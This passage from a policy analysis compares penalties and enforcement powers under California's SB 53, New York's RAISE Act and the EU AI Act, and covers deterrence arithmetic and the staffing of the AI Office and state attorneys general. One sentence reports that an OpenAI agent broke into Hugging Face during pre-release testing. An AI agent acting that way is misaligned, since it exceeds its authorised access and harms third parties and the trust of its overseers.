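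An attorney general who wants more than a penalty therefore has to use a general law. SB 53 and SB 315 leave that route open, and so does the RAISE Act, as IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk management, notes. The table shows the main options. Restitution returns money to the people who lost it, while disgorgement makes a company give up profits from its misconduct even if nobody lost the same amount.

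| Law | Maximum penalty | Injunction | Other money |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | No | No |
| RAISE Act (New York), SB 315 (Illinois) | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | No | No |
| Unfair Competition Law (California) | $2,500 per violation | Yes | Restitution and disgorgement |
| Public nuisance (California) | None | Yes | Cost of removing the hazard |
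| Executive Law 63(12) (New York) | None of its own | Yes | Restitution, damages and disgorgement |
| General Business Law 349 (New York) | $5,000 per violation | Yes | Restitution |

The Unfair Competition Law treats a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. California could argue that a developer who breaches SB 53 also violates this law, and ask a court to order compliance. It could make the same argument against the smaller frontier developers that SB 53's own penalties do not cover. District attorneys can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, so they might act where the attorney general had not.

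Developers would object that the legislature chose the remedies in SB 53 deliberately and that a general law should not add to them. California courts recognise a "safe harbour" for conduct that another law clearly permits, but not for conduct that it merely fails to forbid. Johnson & Johnson claimed this defence because the Food and Drug Administration had cleared its mesh products. The Court of Appeal rejected it because the agency had checked only whether the mesh was equivalent to existing devices, not whether its labels were complete. A frontier developer would have an even weaker defence, since no California agency approves its framework.

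Restitution may bring in little after a safety failure, because the people at risk are often not the developer's customers. Disgorgement avoids that problem, and California's Government Code has allowed the attorney general to seek it in unfair competition cases since 2024. California's suit against OpenAI seeks restitution, disgorgement, an injunction and $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

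Public nuisance is an old legal claim against conduct that endangers a whole community, such as polluting a river. It carries no penalty per violation, so the state does not have to count violations. Instead, the state can ask the court to end the danger at the defendant's expense. In a California case over lead paint, a trial court ordered three manufacturers to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for cleaning up homes, although an appeal reduced the amount. In an AI case, the state has to show that the danger still exists and that it outweighs the social value of the conduct. A developer that has already rebuilt its testing environment could argue that no danger remains.

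New York's Executive Law 63(12) lets the attorney general act against repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business, and a single act can be enough if it affects more than one person. From January 2027, repeated breaches of the RAISE Act could count as illegality, which would let the state seek an injunction, which the Act itself does not provide. General Business Law 349 prohibits deceptive business practices, and an amendment that Hochul signed in December 2025 added unfair and abusive ones. The attorney general can therefore challenge a dangerous practice even if the developer has not misled anyone. Illinois has a comparable statute, the Consumer Fraud and Deceptive Business Practices Act, which allows injunctions and restitution. Its penalty can reach $50,000 for each violation if the state proves intent to defraud.

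## What would the maximum penalties cost a frontier developer?

A developer with worldwide turnover of $20 billion faces a maximum EU fine of $600 million. One violation can cost the same developer at most $1 million in California, and $1 million or $3 million in New York. Illinois sets the same amounts as New York, so the New York calculations below apply to both states.

The AI Act's fixed sum of €15 million doesn't affect the maximum fine for a developer of this size, because 3 percent of turnover exceeds it once turnover passes €500 million. The main state penalties start at $500 million in revenue, so they don't apply to nearly all the providers for which the fixed sum matters. A small provider can therefore face the highest EU maximum relative to its turnover and no penalty under SB 53.

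### How many state violations equal one EU fine

California would need 600 violations of SB 53, each penalised at the maximum, to reach $600 million. New York would need 201 violations of the RAISE Act, the first penalised at $1 million and the rest at $3 million each. If a court applied the $3 million maximum only after an earlier judgment, New York would also need 600. Each further $1 billion of turnover adds $30 million to the EU maximum, as much as the maximum penalties for 30 violations in California or 10 at the higher amount in New York.

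Missed filings alone would be unlikely to add up to that many violations. A developer that never sent California its quarterly risk summaries would commit four violations a year and take 150 years to reach 600, unless a court counted each day as a separate violation.

To match the EU cap under the Unfair Competition Law, California would need to prove 240,000 violations at the maximum of $2,500 each. It has already proved about that many against Johnson & Johnson, where 241,630 violations survived the appeal. At the full $2,500 each, they would have cost the company $604 million. A penalty the size of the EU cap is therefore conceivable in California, though it would be easier to reach under a general consumer law than under the statute written for frontier AI.

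### What five developers could owe

The table applies the same arithmetic to 2025 turnover, the base for an EU fine that the Commission imposes in 2026.

| Developer | Turnover in 2025 | Maximum EU fine | SB 53 violations to match it | RAISE Act violations to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | About $400 billion | About $12 billion | About 12,000 | About 4,000 |
| Meta | About $200 billion | About $6 billion | About 6,000 | About 2,000 |
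| OpenAI | $13 to $14 billion (estimate) | About $400 million | About 400 | About 135 |
| Anthropic | $4.59 billion | $138 million | 138 | 47 |
| Mistral | Probably below €500 million | €15 million | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

The figures for Alphabet and Meta are rounded from the companies' annual results. Christoph estimates in Lawfare that 3 percent of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion, which is of the same order. Both rows use the whole group's turnover, on the assumption that Article 101 counts it. The law firm Freshfields reads the article that way in *EU AI Act unpacked 11*.

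OpenAI is a private company, so its row is an estimate. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, a Bloomberg report citing an unnamed person, puts the company's revenue for July to September 2026 at nearly three times that of a year earlier. That implies about $3.4 billion for the same quarter of 2025, or $13 to $14 billion a year at that rate. OpenAI would have to violate the Unfair Competition Law about 160,000 times for the penalties to match its EU maximum. If a court counted one violation for each person misled, California would have to show that OpenAI misled roughly one resident in 240.

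Anthropic's revenue figure is firmer because it comes from the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company must file before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives the annual revenue figures from it.

Alphabet's maximum penalty is almost 90 times Anthropic's because the cap is a percentage of the provider's total turnover, including sales unrelated to AI, and most of Alphabet's turnover comes from advertising. Differences between the two companies' models don't explain the gap. A cap based on turnover reflects how much a company can pay, but it is a poor measure of how much harm its models could do.

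### Fast growth makes the cap lag behind

News reports on AI companies often give a run rate, also called annualised revenue, which is revenue from a recent short period, often a month, scaled up to a full year. Booked revenue is what the company recorded over a completed period. Article 101 refers to turnover in the preceding financial year, so a run rate isn't used to calculate the cap, though it gives an idea of how the cap may change.

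A company's run rate and its booked revenue can differ greatly. The research firm Sacra's *Anthropic* profile estimates the company's run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025, about twice what it booked that year, and at $80 billion at the end of October 2026. Three percent of $80 billion is $2.4 billion, which is 17 times the most the Commission could fine Anthropic in December 2026. For OpenAI, EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports a run rate of about $50 billion, unchanged for two months. OpenAI booked $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter, which would be $40 billion over a full year at the same pace.

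Anthropic shows how much the choice of base year matters:

| Base year | Anthropic's booked revenue | Maximum EU fine |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | €15 million, because 3 percent is only $11.6 million |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $138 million |
| 2026, first nine months only | $33.2 billion | $997 million |

If the Commission fined Anthropic in December 2026, and the cap were based on revenue in the year before the decision, the maximum fine would be $138 million. If the Commission waited until January 2027, the maximum for the same breach would be at least seven times higher, even without counting revenue from the last three months of 2026. If the cap were instead based on revenue in the year before the breach, the cap for a breach committed in 2025 would depend on 2024 revenue. The maximum would then be the fixed sum of €15 million, which Anthropic now earns in less than two and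 a half hours.

The $138 million maximum fine, based on 2025 revenue, is also small compared with Anthropic's current business. The company's revenue for April to June 2026 alone was more than twice its revenue for all of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. From July to September it took in about $184 million a day, so the fine equals about 18 hours of sales. The fine would have covered less than three days of computing at the rate Anthropic spent in the first half of the year.

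The lag can also hurt a company. If a developer lost most of its customers in 2027 and the Commission fined it that year, the cap would still be based on its 2026 turnover.

The state laws have a similar problem because their $500 million threshold is also based on revenue from the preceding calendar year, according to Morrison Foerster. Had SB 53 been in force in 2025, Anthropic's 2024 revenue would have exempted it from the law's penalties throughout 2025, even though it earned $4.59 billion that year. The next company to grow that fast could also be exempt for a year.

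Because the cap is based on turnover, losses also do not lower it. Anthropic made an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, and *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, most of it an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic earned its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, which a maximum fine based on that year's turnover would wipe out.

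How a company books its sales could matter more. Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese news item on the filing, reports that about 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 sales came through distribution partners such as Amazon and Google. A developer that records the customer's full payment for such a sale has higher turnover, and so a higher cap, than one that records only the amount left after the partner's share. Bloomberg cautions that OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue differently, so the rows for the two companies may not be strictly comparable.

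### When is a penalty large enough to deter?

The economist Gary Becker proposed a simple way to think about this in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), and A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell later developed the theory of public enforcement that grew out of it. A company that considers breaking a rule compares its gain from the breach, g, with the penalty, F, multiplied by the probability p that it will have to pay. The penalty deters the company only if

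p × F ≥ g.

The probability of payment is the chance that the enforcer notices the breach, decides to pursue it, proves it and successfully defends the penalty in any appeal.

The developer with $20 billion in turnover could skip a set of safety tests and release a model five days early. If each of those days brought an extra $10 million in profit, it would gain $50 million, slightly less than its turnover for one day. The maximum EU fine of $600 million would deter it if p, the chance of paying the fine, were at least 50/600, or about 8 percent.

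A single SB 53 penalty of $1 million cannot deter this breach, because the developer would keep $49 million even if it were certain to pay. If payment were certain, it would take 50 violations at the maximum penalty to cancel the gain in California and 18 in New York. If the developer put its chance of paying at one in four, it would take 200 in California and 68 in New York.

One implication of Becker's framework favours the EU's design. Detecting violations costs the state money, while raising the fine costs it almost nothing, so an enforcer with few investigators can in principle make up for a low probability of detection with a high fine. The AI Office can make this trade-off, but a state attorney general with a single violation to plead can't, because the fine stays at $1 million even if more investigators make detection certain.

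Polinsky and Shavell also argue that the size of a penalty should depend on the harm, not on the company's gain. In the basic case, the penalty should equal the expected harm divided by p, so that a company on average pays for the damage it causes. Suppose that skipping the tests raises the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point. The expected harm is $10 million. With a one in four chance of paying, the right penalty would be $40 million, far below the EU cap and 40 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. But the developer in the example would still skip the tests, since it would expect to pay $10 million and gain $50 million. Whether that is acceptable depends on what one thinks a safety rule is for. Economists often accept a breach whose gain exceeds its harm, but a legislature that wants the tests done every time needs to tie the penalty to the gain. The estimate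 of harm is also the least certain number here, because nobody knows how much a skipped test adds to the risk of a catastrophe, and a small change in the assumed percentage changes the answer a great deal.

The 8 percent is a lower limit, because few fines reach the legal maximum. If the developer expects a fine of $60 million, a tenth of the cap, it would have to believe it had an 83 percent chance of paying to be deterred. If it expects $30 million, the EU fine cannot deter the breach either. A high cap lets the Commission set fines large enough to deter, but deterrence depends on the fine companies expect, and they have no past fines for general-purpose models to go by.

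The formula also leaves out every cost except the penalty, which makes the states look weaker than they are. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists a loss of goodwill among the AI-using public as a risk of breaching SB 53. Such a loss can be expensive for a company about to sell shares. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in November 2026, and a 0.1 percent fall from that valuation would cost its shareholders $1.4 billion, ten times the maximum EU fine on its 2025 turnover. Nobody knows whether a penalty case would move the price even that much.

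A state lawsuit also leads to discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant documents. Internal messages may become public at trial, and people harmed by a model may use them in their own lawsuits. A court's finding that a developer ignored its own safety framework could help these plaintiffs argue that the developer was negligent. The Commission's procedure has no real equivalent to discovery, although its decisions can also prompt private lawsuits.

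One can add these costs to the formula as L. For a single SB 53 penalty with an even chance of payment, the condition becomes 0.5 × ($1 million + L) ≥ $50 million, so L has to be at least $99 million. The penalty is then about 1 percent of what deters the company. The formula probably understates deterrence somewhat, because a developer bears legal fees and bad publicity even in a case it wins. On this view, SB 53's penalty clause matters chiefly because it lets the attorney general bring a case.

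A more basic objection is that companies don't decide this way. Many managers follow a law because it is the law, and a safety team may refuse to skip a test whatever the expected fine. Other managers underestimate their chance of being caught. The formula is most useful for identifying which breaches would be profitable for a company that did calculate. For a frontier developer, a large share of those breaches are worth more than $1 million.

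### What losing the European market would cost

A fine may not be the most expensive thing the Commission can impose, since it can also order a model off the EU market.

A fine of 3 percent of annual turnover equals about 11 days of worldwide revenue. If Europe accounts for 20 percent of turnover, the developer would lose the same amount by going about 55 days without European sales. For the developer with $20 billion in turnover, European sales are $4 billion a year, or about $11 million a day, which comes to $600 million over 55 days. The number of days depends only on Europe's share of turnover. It is 110 days if the share is 10 percent and 33 days if it is a third. Anthropic earned about a third of its 2025 revenue outside the United States, so Europe's share cannot have been higher than a third and was probably well below it.

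A fast-growing company reaches the break-even point much sooner, because the cap depends on last year's turnover while a withdrawal reduces this year's. If Europe brought in 20 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, European revenue was about $37 million a day. Four days out of the European market would then have cost Anthropic more in revenue than the maximum fine the Commission could impose at the time.

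A fine reduces profit by its full amount, but a developer that stopped serving Europe would lose less profit than revenue, because it would also stop paying for the computing those customers used. If it saved half of the lost revenue in costs, the 55 days would become 110. The actual saving depends on the developer's contracts. Anthropic has committed more than $500 billion to six suppliers over a decade, and it told investors that many portions of those agreements cannot be cancelled or require payment regardless of use. Anthropic could still use the idle chips to serve customers elsewhere or train its next model.

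A withdrawal may also cover only one model, and a developer that can offer European customers last year's version instead will keep part of the revenue. But a withdrawal, unlike a fine of any size, would lead some business customers to switch to a competitor within those weeks and not come back. The developer would then keep losing revenue long after the Commission had let the model return.

The size of the developer's European business also limits how much pressure the Commission can apply through fines. A fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover equals 15 percent of this developer's annual European revenue. If it expected to pay that every year and made less than 15 percent profit on its European sales, it would do better to leave the European market, though it would still owe fines for past breaches. A single fine gives it little reason to leave, since about two months out of the market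 would cost it as much revenue as the fine.

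## What can the AI Office investigate, and with what staff?

The Commission needs evidence before it can fine a provider or take its model off the European market. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and answers, test the model and require changes, but the AI Office prefers to start with an informal conversation. At the end of July 2026, the Office had 145 staff, about half of them in the two units that deal with compliance and AI safety.

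| Step | What the Commission needs first | What the provider may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | Nothing | To take part |
| Request for information (Article 91) | A link to compliance with the Act | Information that is not necessary for that purpose |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | Insufficient answers, or a systemic risk to investigate | Access, but only if neither ground applies |
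| Required measures (Article 93) | A necessary and appropriate measure; for risk mitigation, also an evaluation that raised serious concern | Nothing, though it can go to court |
| Binding commitments (Article 93) | An offer from the provider of a model with systemic risk | To make an offer |

### Informal dialogue

In a technical compliance dialogue, the AI Office asks a provider how it assesses and reduces the risks of its models. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office planned to continue these dialogues after August 2026 and, if anything, intensify them. Providers of models with systemic risk must also report some things to the Commission without being asked, such as that they are developing such a model or that a serious incident has occurred.

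Articles 91 to 93 do not oblige a provider to join an informal dialogue, so the AI Office learns what the provider is willing to share. In March 2026 an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated, even over the summary of training data that the Act requires (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The voluntary route thus seems to have worked least well with the larger providers, which matter most. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the AI Office's own approach before August as very cooperative (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

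The AI Office can now compel companies to answer its questions. Its first formal requests went partly to companies that had skipped the dialogues, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

### Requests for information

*Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that the Act requires a provider to draw up, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach, so it can use these requests for routine checks. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the request is sent.

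The provider must answer a request made under Article 91. Its lawyers can reply for it, but it remains responsible for any mistake they make. Its best ground for withholding a document is to argue that the document has no bearing on compliance and so is not "necessary", as the article requires. Article 91 itself has no exception for trade secrets. If the provider withholds a document, it risks a fine if the Commission and the court read "necessary" more broadly than it does.

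The AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information", which has caused some confusion about whether recipients must answer. According to Mondaq, the amended Act distinguishes simple requests from requests made by formal decision for AI systems such as chatbots. Nobody has to answer a simple request, although a false answer can lead to a fine. The Commission can penalise an incomplete answer only if it made the request by formal decision. Under Article 91, which covers models, there is no such distinction, and the provider "shall supply" the information. A model provider that ignored a request because of its title would be taking a considerable risk.

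Outsiders can give the AI Office reason to investigate. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a legal right to complain about the model's provider, and the AI Office has opened a channel for them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also describes a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with providers. The public complaint tool covers only AI systems, so users can report a chatbot through it but not the underlying model.

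### Testing the model

The AI Office can evaluate a model to find out how it behaves, rather than relying on what the provider wrote about it. *Article 92*, as reproduced by the European Commission, allows this if the provider's answers to the Office's requests were insufficient to assess compliance. For a model with systemic risk, the Office may also run an evaluation to investigate a risk at EU level, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The Office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which has a representative from every member state, but Article 92 does not require the Board's consent.

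The Commission can ask for access to a model through an API, an interface that lets outside software send inputs to the model and receive its outputs, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is enough to check whether a model will help someone plan a cyberattack, but it is much less useful for finding out how the developer trained the model or monitors it. Article 92 does not mention model weights. Its broad wording may well cover them, but a developer worried about theft would have reason to dispute this.

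A provider can also dispute the grounds for an evaluation, for example by arguing that its written answers were complete. That argument may work for an ordinary model, but it is weaker for a model with systemic risk, because the Commission can investigate that risk even if the answers are complete.

The obstacle may also lie outside the AI Act. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's model Mythos after US export control orders, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and an unnamed EU official admitted that this could happen again. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had told the European Parliament that access would become mandatory in August 2026 where necessary. But a fine from Brussels doesn't help much if a developer's own government forbids it to open the model to foreigners, because the developer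 then has to disobey one or the other.

It is also unclear how far the AI Office's powers reach before a model's release. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face during a test. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that the Act's application to the breach was unclear because the Act generally exempts testing before release. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, argue that current rules do not cover research, testing or development. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, however, told reporters that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

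The Commission's reading would let the AI Office investigate the kind of accident that worries people most. Under the lawmakers' reading, the office might have to wait until the developer put the model on the market, even if testing had gone very badly. A developer that wanted to keep the office out of its test environment would almost certainly argue for the lawmakers' reading in court.

### Requiring changes

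*Article 93* of the AI Act allows the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to request that a provider comply with the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, such as documentation, take measures to reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that does not carry out a requested measure.

The conditions differ, which could slow down a serious case. If a provider has no copyright policy, the Commission can require one as soon as it discovers this. It can require measures against a systemic risk only after its evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on compliance with duties covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which sets out the extra duties for models with systemic risk. A provider that skipped its risk assessment could therefore argue that the Commission may fine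 it but may not order it to do the assessment before evaluating the model.

The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model on the sole condition that doing so is necessary and appropriate. In principle, it could remove a model from the market without an evaluation, even though it needs one to order a smaller safety measure. A court would probably still expect good technical evidence before accepting that a withdrawal was necessary.

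A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. Only providers of models with systemic risk can do this, and the commitments must address such a risk, so a provider cannot settle a copyright problem this way. Joel Christoph argues in Lawfare that the AI Office's first dialogues with providers will set expectations, and that if they end in vague, non-binding assurances, providers will conclude that the office does not want a confrontation.

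### What the 2026 amendments added

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office more to supervise a week before its enforcement powers over models took effect. Besides AI systems built on a model from the same provider, the Office now supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* lists areas that stay with national authorities, including law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions.

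The AI Office must enforce the Act's bans and transparency rules for the systems it supervises. The transparency rules require chatbots to tell users that they are not human and providers to mark AI-generated content. The amendments also provide for an EU-level sandbox, a controlled setting where companies can test AI systems under supervision, according to 1848's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, a copy of a Commission press release. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports a plan to hire 53 more people for centralised enforcement and a sandbox.

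The amendments also added powers, but not over models. According to Mondaq, the new Article 75a lets the AI Office inspect a provider's premises and interview people during the inspection. Articles 91 to 93 contain no power to enter an office or question an engineer about a model. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI company staff, without mentioning this limit.

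The AI Office could therefore learn more about a model by investigating the chatbot built on it. If it inspected a developer over a chatbot's missing safeguards, it could interview the people responsible for them, some of whom may also have worked on the model. But the interview has to concern the subject of the investigation, so the AI Office could not use a labelling case to ask about the risk of biological weapons.

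The AI Office and the Commission's Digital Services Act team both have reason to examine ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated a very large online search engine under that Act. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments. That could save the AI Office some work, but someone first has to build the shared system.

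### How many people work there

The AI Office had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025 and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of that year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, later asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Virkkunen gave a newer count in her written answer, which Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A Commission official gave Soares the most detailed count.

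| Date | Whole office | Regulation and compliance unit | AI safety unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | | |
| Mid-2026 | More than 140 | | Over 40, most with technical backgrounds |
| 30 July 2026 | 145 | 34 | 38 |
| September 2026 | | | About 40 |

If the AI Office had hired all 35 people and lost nobody, it would have had about 160 staff by the end of 2025. Seven months later it had 145. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page still gives the older figure, and The New Indian Express repeated it in October 2026.

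Many of the AI Office's 145 staff do not work on supervision, because the office also funds research, promotes the use of AI and has a unit for health and life sciences. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people, and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI counted about 35 working on enforcement. Both numbers are close to the size of just one of the two enforcement units, which together have 72 people. The compliance unit's name and the AI Office's wider duties suggest that some of the 72 work on other parts of the Act, so the number who supervise general-purpose models is probably between 35 and 72.

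### The 38 extra posts

The EU had not begun adding 38 people to the AI Office when Fortune reported at the end of July 2026 that it was "now expanding" the office by that number. The official who spoke to Soares described the 38 posts as a proposal that depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for applications that closed on 8 September, announces about 40 jobs for contract agents during 2027, all to strengthen enforcement of the AI Act. The Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment if the funding does not come through. These are almost certainly the same posts, which means the AI Office had not filled any of them by early December 2026. The safety unit was also about the same size in September as in July.

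The call is for technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals. The technology specialists would build tests for dangerous capabilities, run evaluations and investigate suspected breaches in teams with lawyers. The skills wanted include finding ways around a model's safeguards, protecting model weights and reading a model's internal workings. The operations specialists would keep track of each provider and flag missed deadlines, which matters when dozens of companies must answer the AI Office.

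### Why it is hard to hire

The AI Office competes for experts with the companies it supervises. In 2025 it advertised jobs paying between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, according to Transformer, and EU staff pay little tax. Top technical staff at AI companies can earn more than $1 million. András Baneth, a consultant on EU careers, told Transformer that the Commission's rigid pay scales leave it little room to offer more.

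Staff must also be EU citizens, which rules out most of the world's AI researchers. Siddhi Pal of Interface said the European pool is very small and many in it prefer the United States, or European cities with an AI industry, to Brussels. The Commission also wants a balance between the 27 nationalities. Baneth doubted that any rule sets the distribution, but the European Commission's AI Office vacancy notice, *Legal Officer* (2026), refers to a list of underrepresented member states, so nationality evidently plays some role.

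Hiring is also slow. A contract agent has to enter a central database, pass a computer-based multiple-choice test and wait for a suitable vacancy. This took several months in 2025, and some candidates accepted other jobs in the meantime. Senior posts took longer to fill. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty in autumn 2025. The safety unit also had no head at that time.

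Those who join as contract agents may not stay long. Their first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to six years in total. In some cases the Commission can take up to ten years to impose a fine, so an engineer who starts an investigation may leave before it ends. At least two people moved from the AI Office to the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025.

The AI Office has still attracted some good people. It hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and its safety unit recruited from Oxford, Google and the UK institute. Many researchers accept lower pay for work they consider important, but the AI Office cannot count on that to fill all 40 posts, especially when it offers a one-year contract.

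### Help from outside

The AI Office can draw on outside experts for expertise it cannot hire. By August 2026 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. His tasks include model testing and evaluation. The scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts, had recently held its first meeting.

Besides advising, the panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, which gives the office grounds to evaluate the model. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider that the panel needs for its work. The Commission can appoint panel members or other independent experts to evaluate a model. According to the Portuguese research funder FCT, members need a doctorate or equivalent experience, serve renewable terms of 24 months and must be independent of all AI providers. Up to a fifth may come from outside the EU and its EFTA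 neighbours (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland), which avoids part of the citizenship problem.

The panel's 60 experts are not comparable to the safety unit's staff of about 40, because they advise, whereas a case needs people who spend months reading logs, drafting questions and answering the provider's objections. The panel also supports national authorities at their request, according to the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026). The independence rule is sensible, but it also excludes everyone who currently works on the models at the companies.

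Other bodies can help with particular problems. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission department to which the AI Office belongs, and Anthropic offered the agency access to Mythos. *Article 84* of the AI Act requires the Commission to designate at least one testing support structure for AI. A shortage of people qualified to assess frontier models may limit all of these arrangements. Christoph considers the pool of independent evaluators even thinner than the AI Office's own unit.

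### Is the AI Office understaffed?

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 people; they now have 72. According to Christoph in Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain found the projected staff and budget inadequate in a report and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter, according to the Czech report *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026).

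How many more people the AI Office needs to reach 160 depends on which current staff count. If all 72 people in the two units count and the Commission fills 40 posts in 2027, the total would be 112, leaving 48 to add over the following three years, or 16 a year. The whole office grew by about 20 people between autumn 2025 and July 2026, so that pace is possible if most new posts go to enforcement. If only the safety unit's 38 people count and all 40 recruits join them, the office would need another 82, or about 27 a year. It has not grown that fast recently, and it must also replace everyone who leaves.

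The usual comparison is with the UK's AI Security Institute, which studies the same models. In August 2025 the institute had about 250 people, 90 of them technical. That is between two and four times the technical staff of the AI Office's safety unit in mid-2026, depending on how large a majority Virkkunen meant. The institute can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles and pay above normal civil service rates. It also began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to figures from the Center for Future Generations that Transformer cites. (Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 would have covered the AI Office's sum in about seven hours.)

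But the UK institute has no equivalent law to enforce, so its staff can spend their time on research. The AI Office must also send requests, protect business secrets and write findings that can withstand a court challenge. The comparison shows that a European government can recruit a large technical team when it relaxes the usual hiring rules, but not how many people an enforcer needs.

The Commission's team for the Digital Services Act is a closer comparison for the AI Office, because it also investigates large American companies and can propose fines. Christoph notes that the team had a larger staff and could draw on years of experience with EU competition law. The AI Office is still building that experience, in a field that changes faster.

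The safety unit's 38 people come to fewer than five for each of eight developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and X), and they also have to design tests and follow new risks. Five people can read a safety report and ask good questions about it, but they would struggle to evaluate a new model every few months while the developer's lawyers contest each step. This shortage of staff is a reason to follow Touzet's advice to concentrate on the most capable models, but it also limits how far the AI Office can do so, because putting 20 of the 38 on a single serious case would leave 18 for the other seven developers.

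## What can state attorneys general investigate, and with what staff?

State attorneys general can demand a developer's documents and question its employees under oath, even before they sue. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets them test a model, so they depend on reports, employees and the developer's records for technical evidence. California planned eight posts to enforce SB 53. New York announced a dedicated AI unit in November 2026 and was still hiring for it at the end of that month.

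### Before a lawsuit

To compel answers, an attorney general starts with an investigative subpoena. California's Government Code lets the attorney general demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony on any matter within the department's jurisdiction. Executive Law 63(12) gives New York's attorney general a similar power to investigate repeated fraud or illegality. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the US Supreme Court held that a federal agency may investigate simply to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law, and California's courts apply a similar test to state subpoenas. The demand must still be reasonably specific and relevant to the inquiry.

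California served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued the company about seven weeks later.

State attorneys general have an advantage over the AI Office because they can question people, a power the Office lacks when it investigates models. A state lawyer can ask the head of a safety team who decided to skip a test and who objected, and a false answer under oath may be perjury. Employees can refuse to answer if the answer could incriminate them, but a company cannot withhold its documents on that ground.

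A subpoena is weaker than the AI Office's requests for information in one respect, because a developer can't be fined just for ignoring it. The attorney general has to ask a judge to enforce it, and the developer risks punishment only if it then disobeys the judge. A developer can delay complying for weeks or months by disputing how much the subpoena covers.

A company can also withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. After an incident, a company that puts its lawyers in charge of the internal review may claim that the review is privileged. The underlying logs and messages would not become privileged just because a lawyer had read them, but the state would have to interpret them itself.

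### During a lawsuit

Once the state has sued, discovery lets it demand more documents, question current and former employees at length, and ask the company to admit or deny specific facts. The company can do the same to the state, within limits, and a judge settles any disputes. In a large case, discovery can take years.

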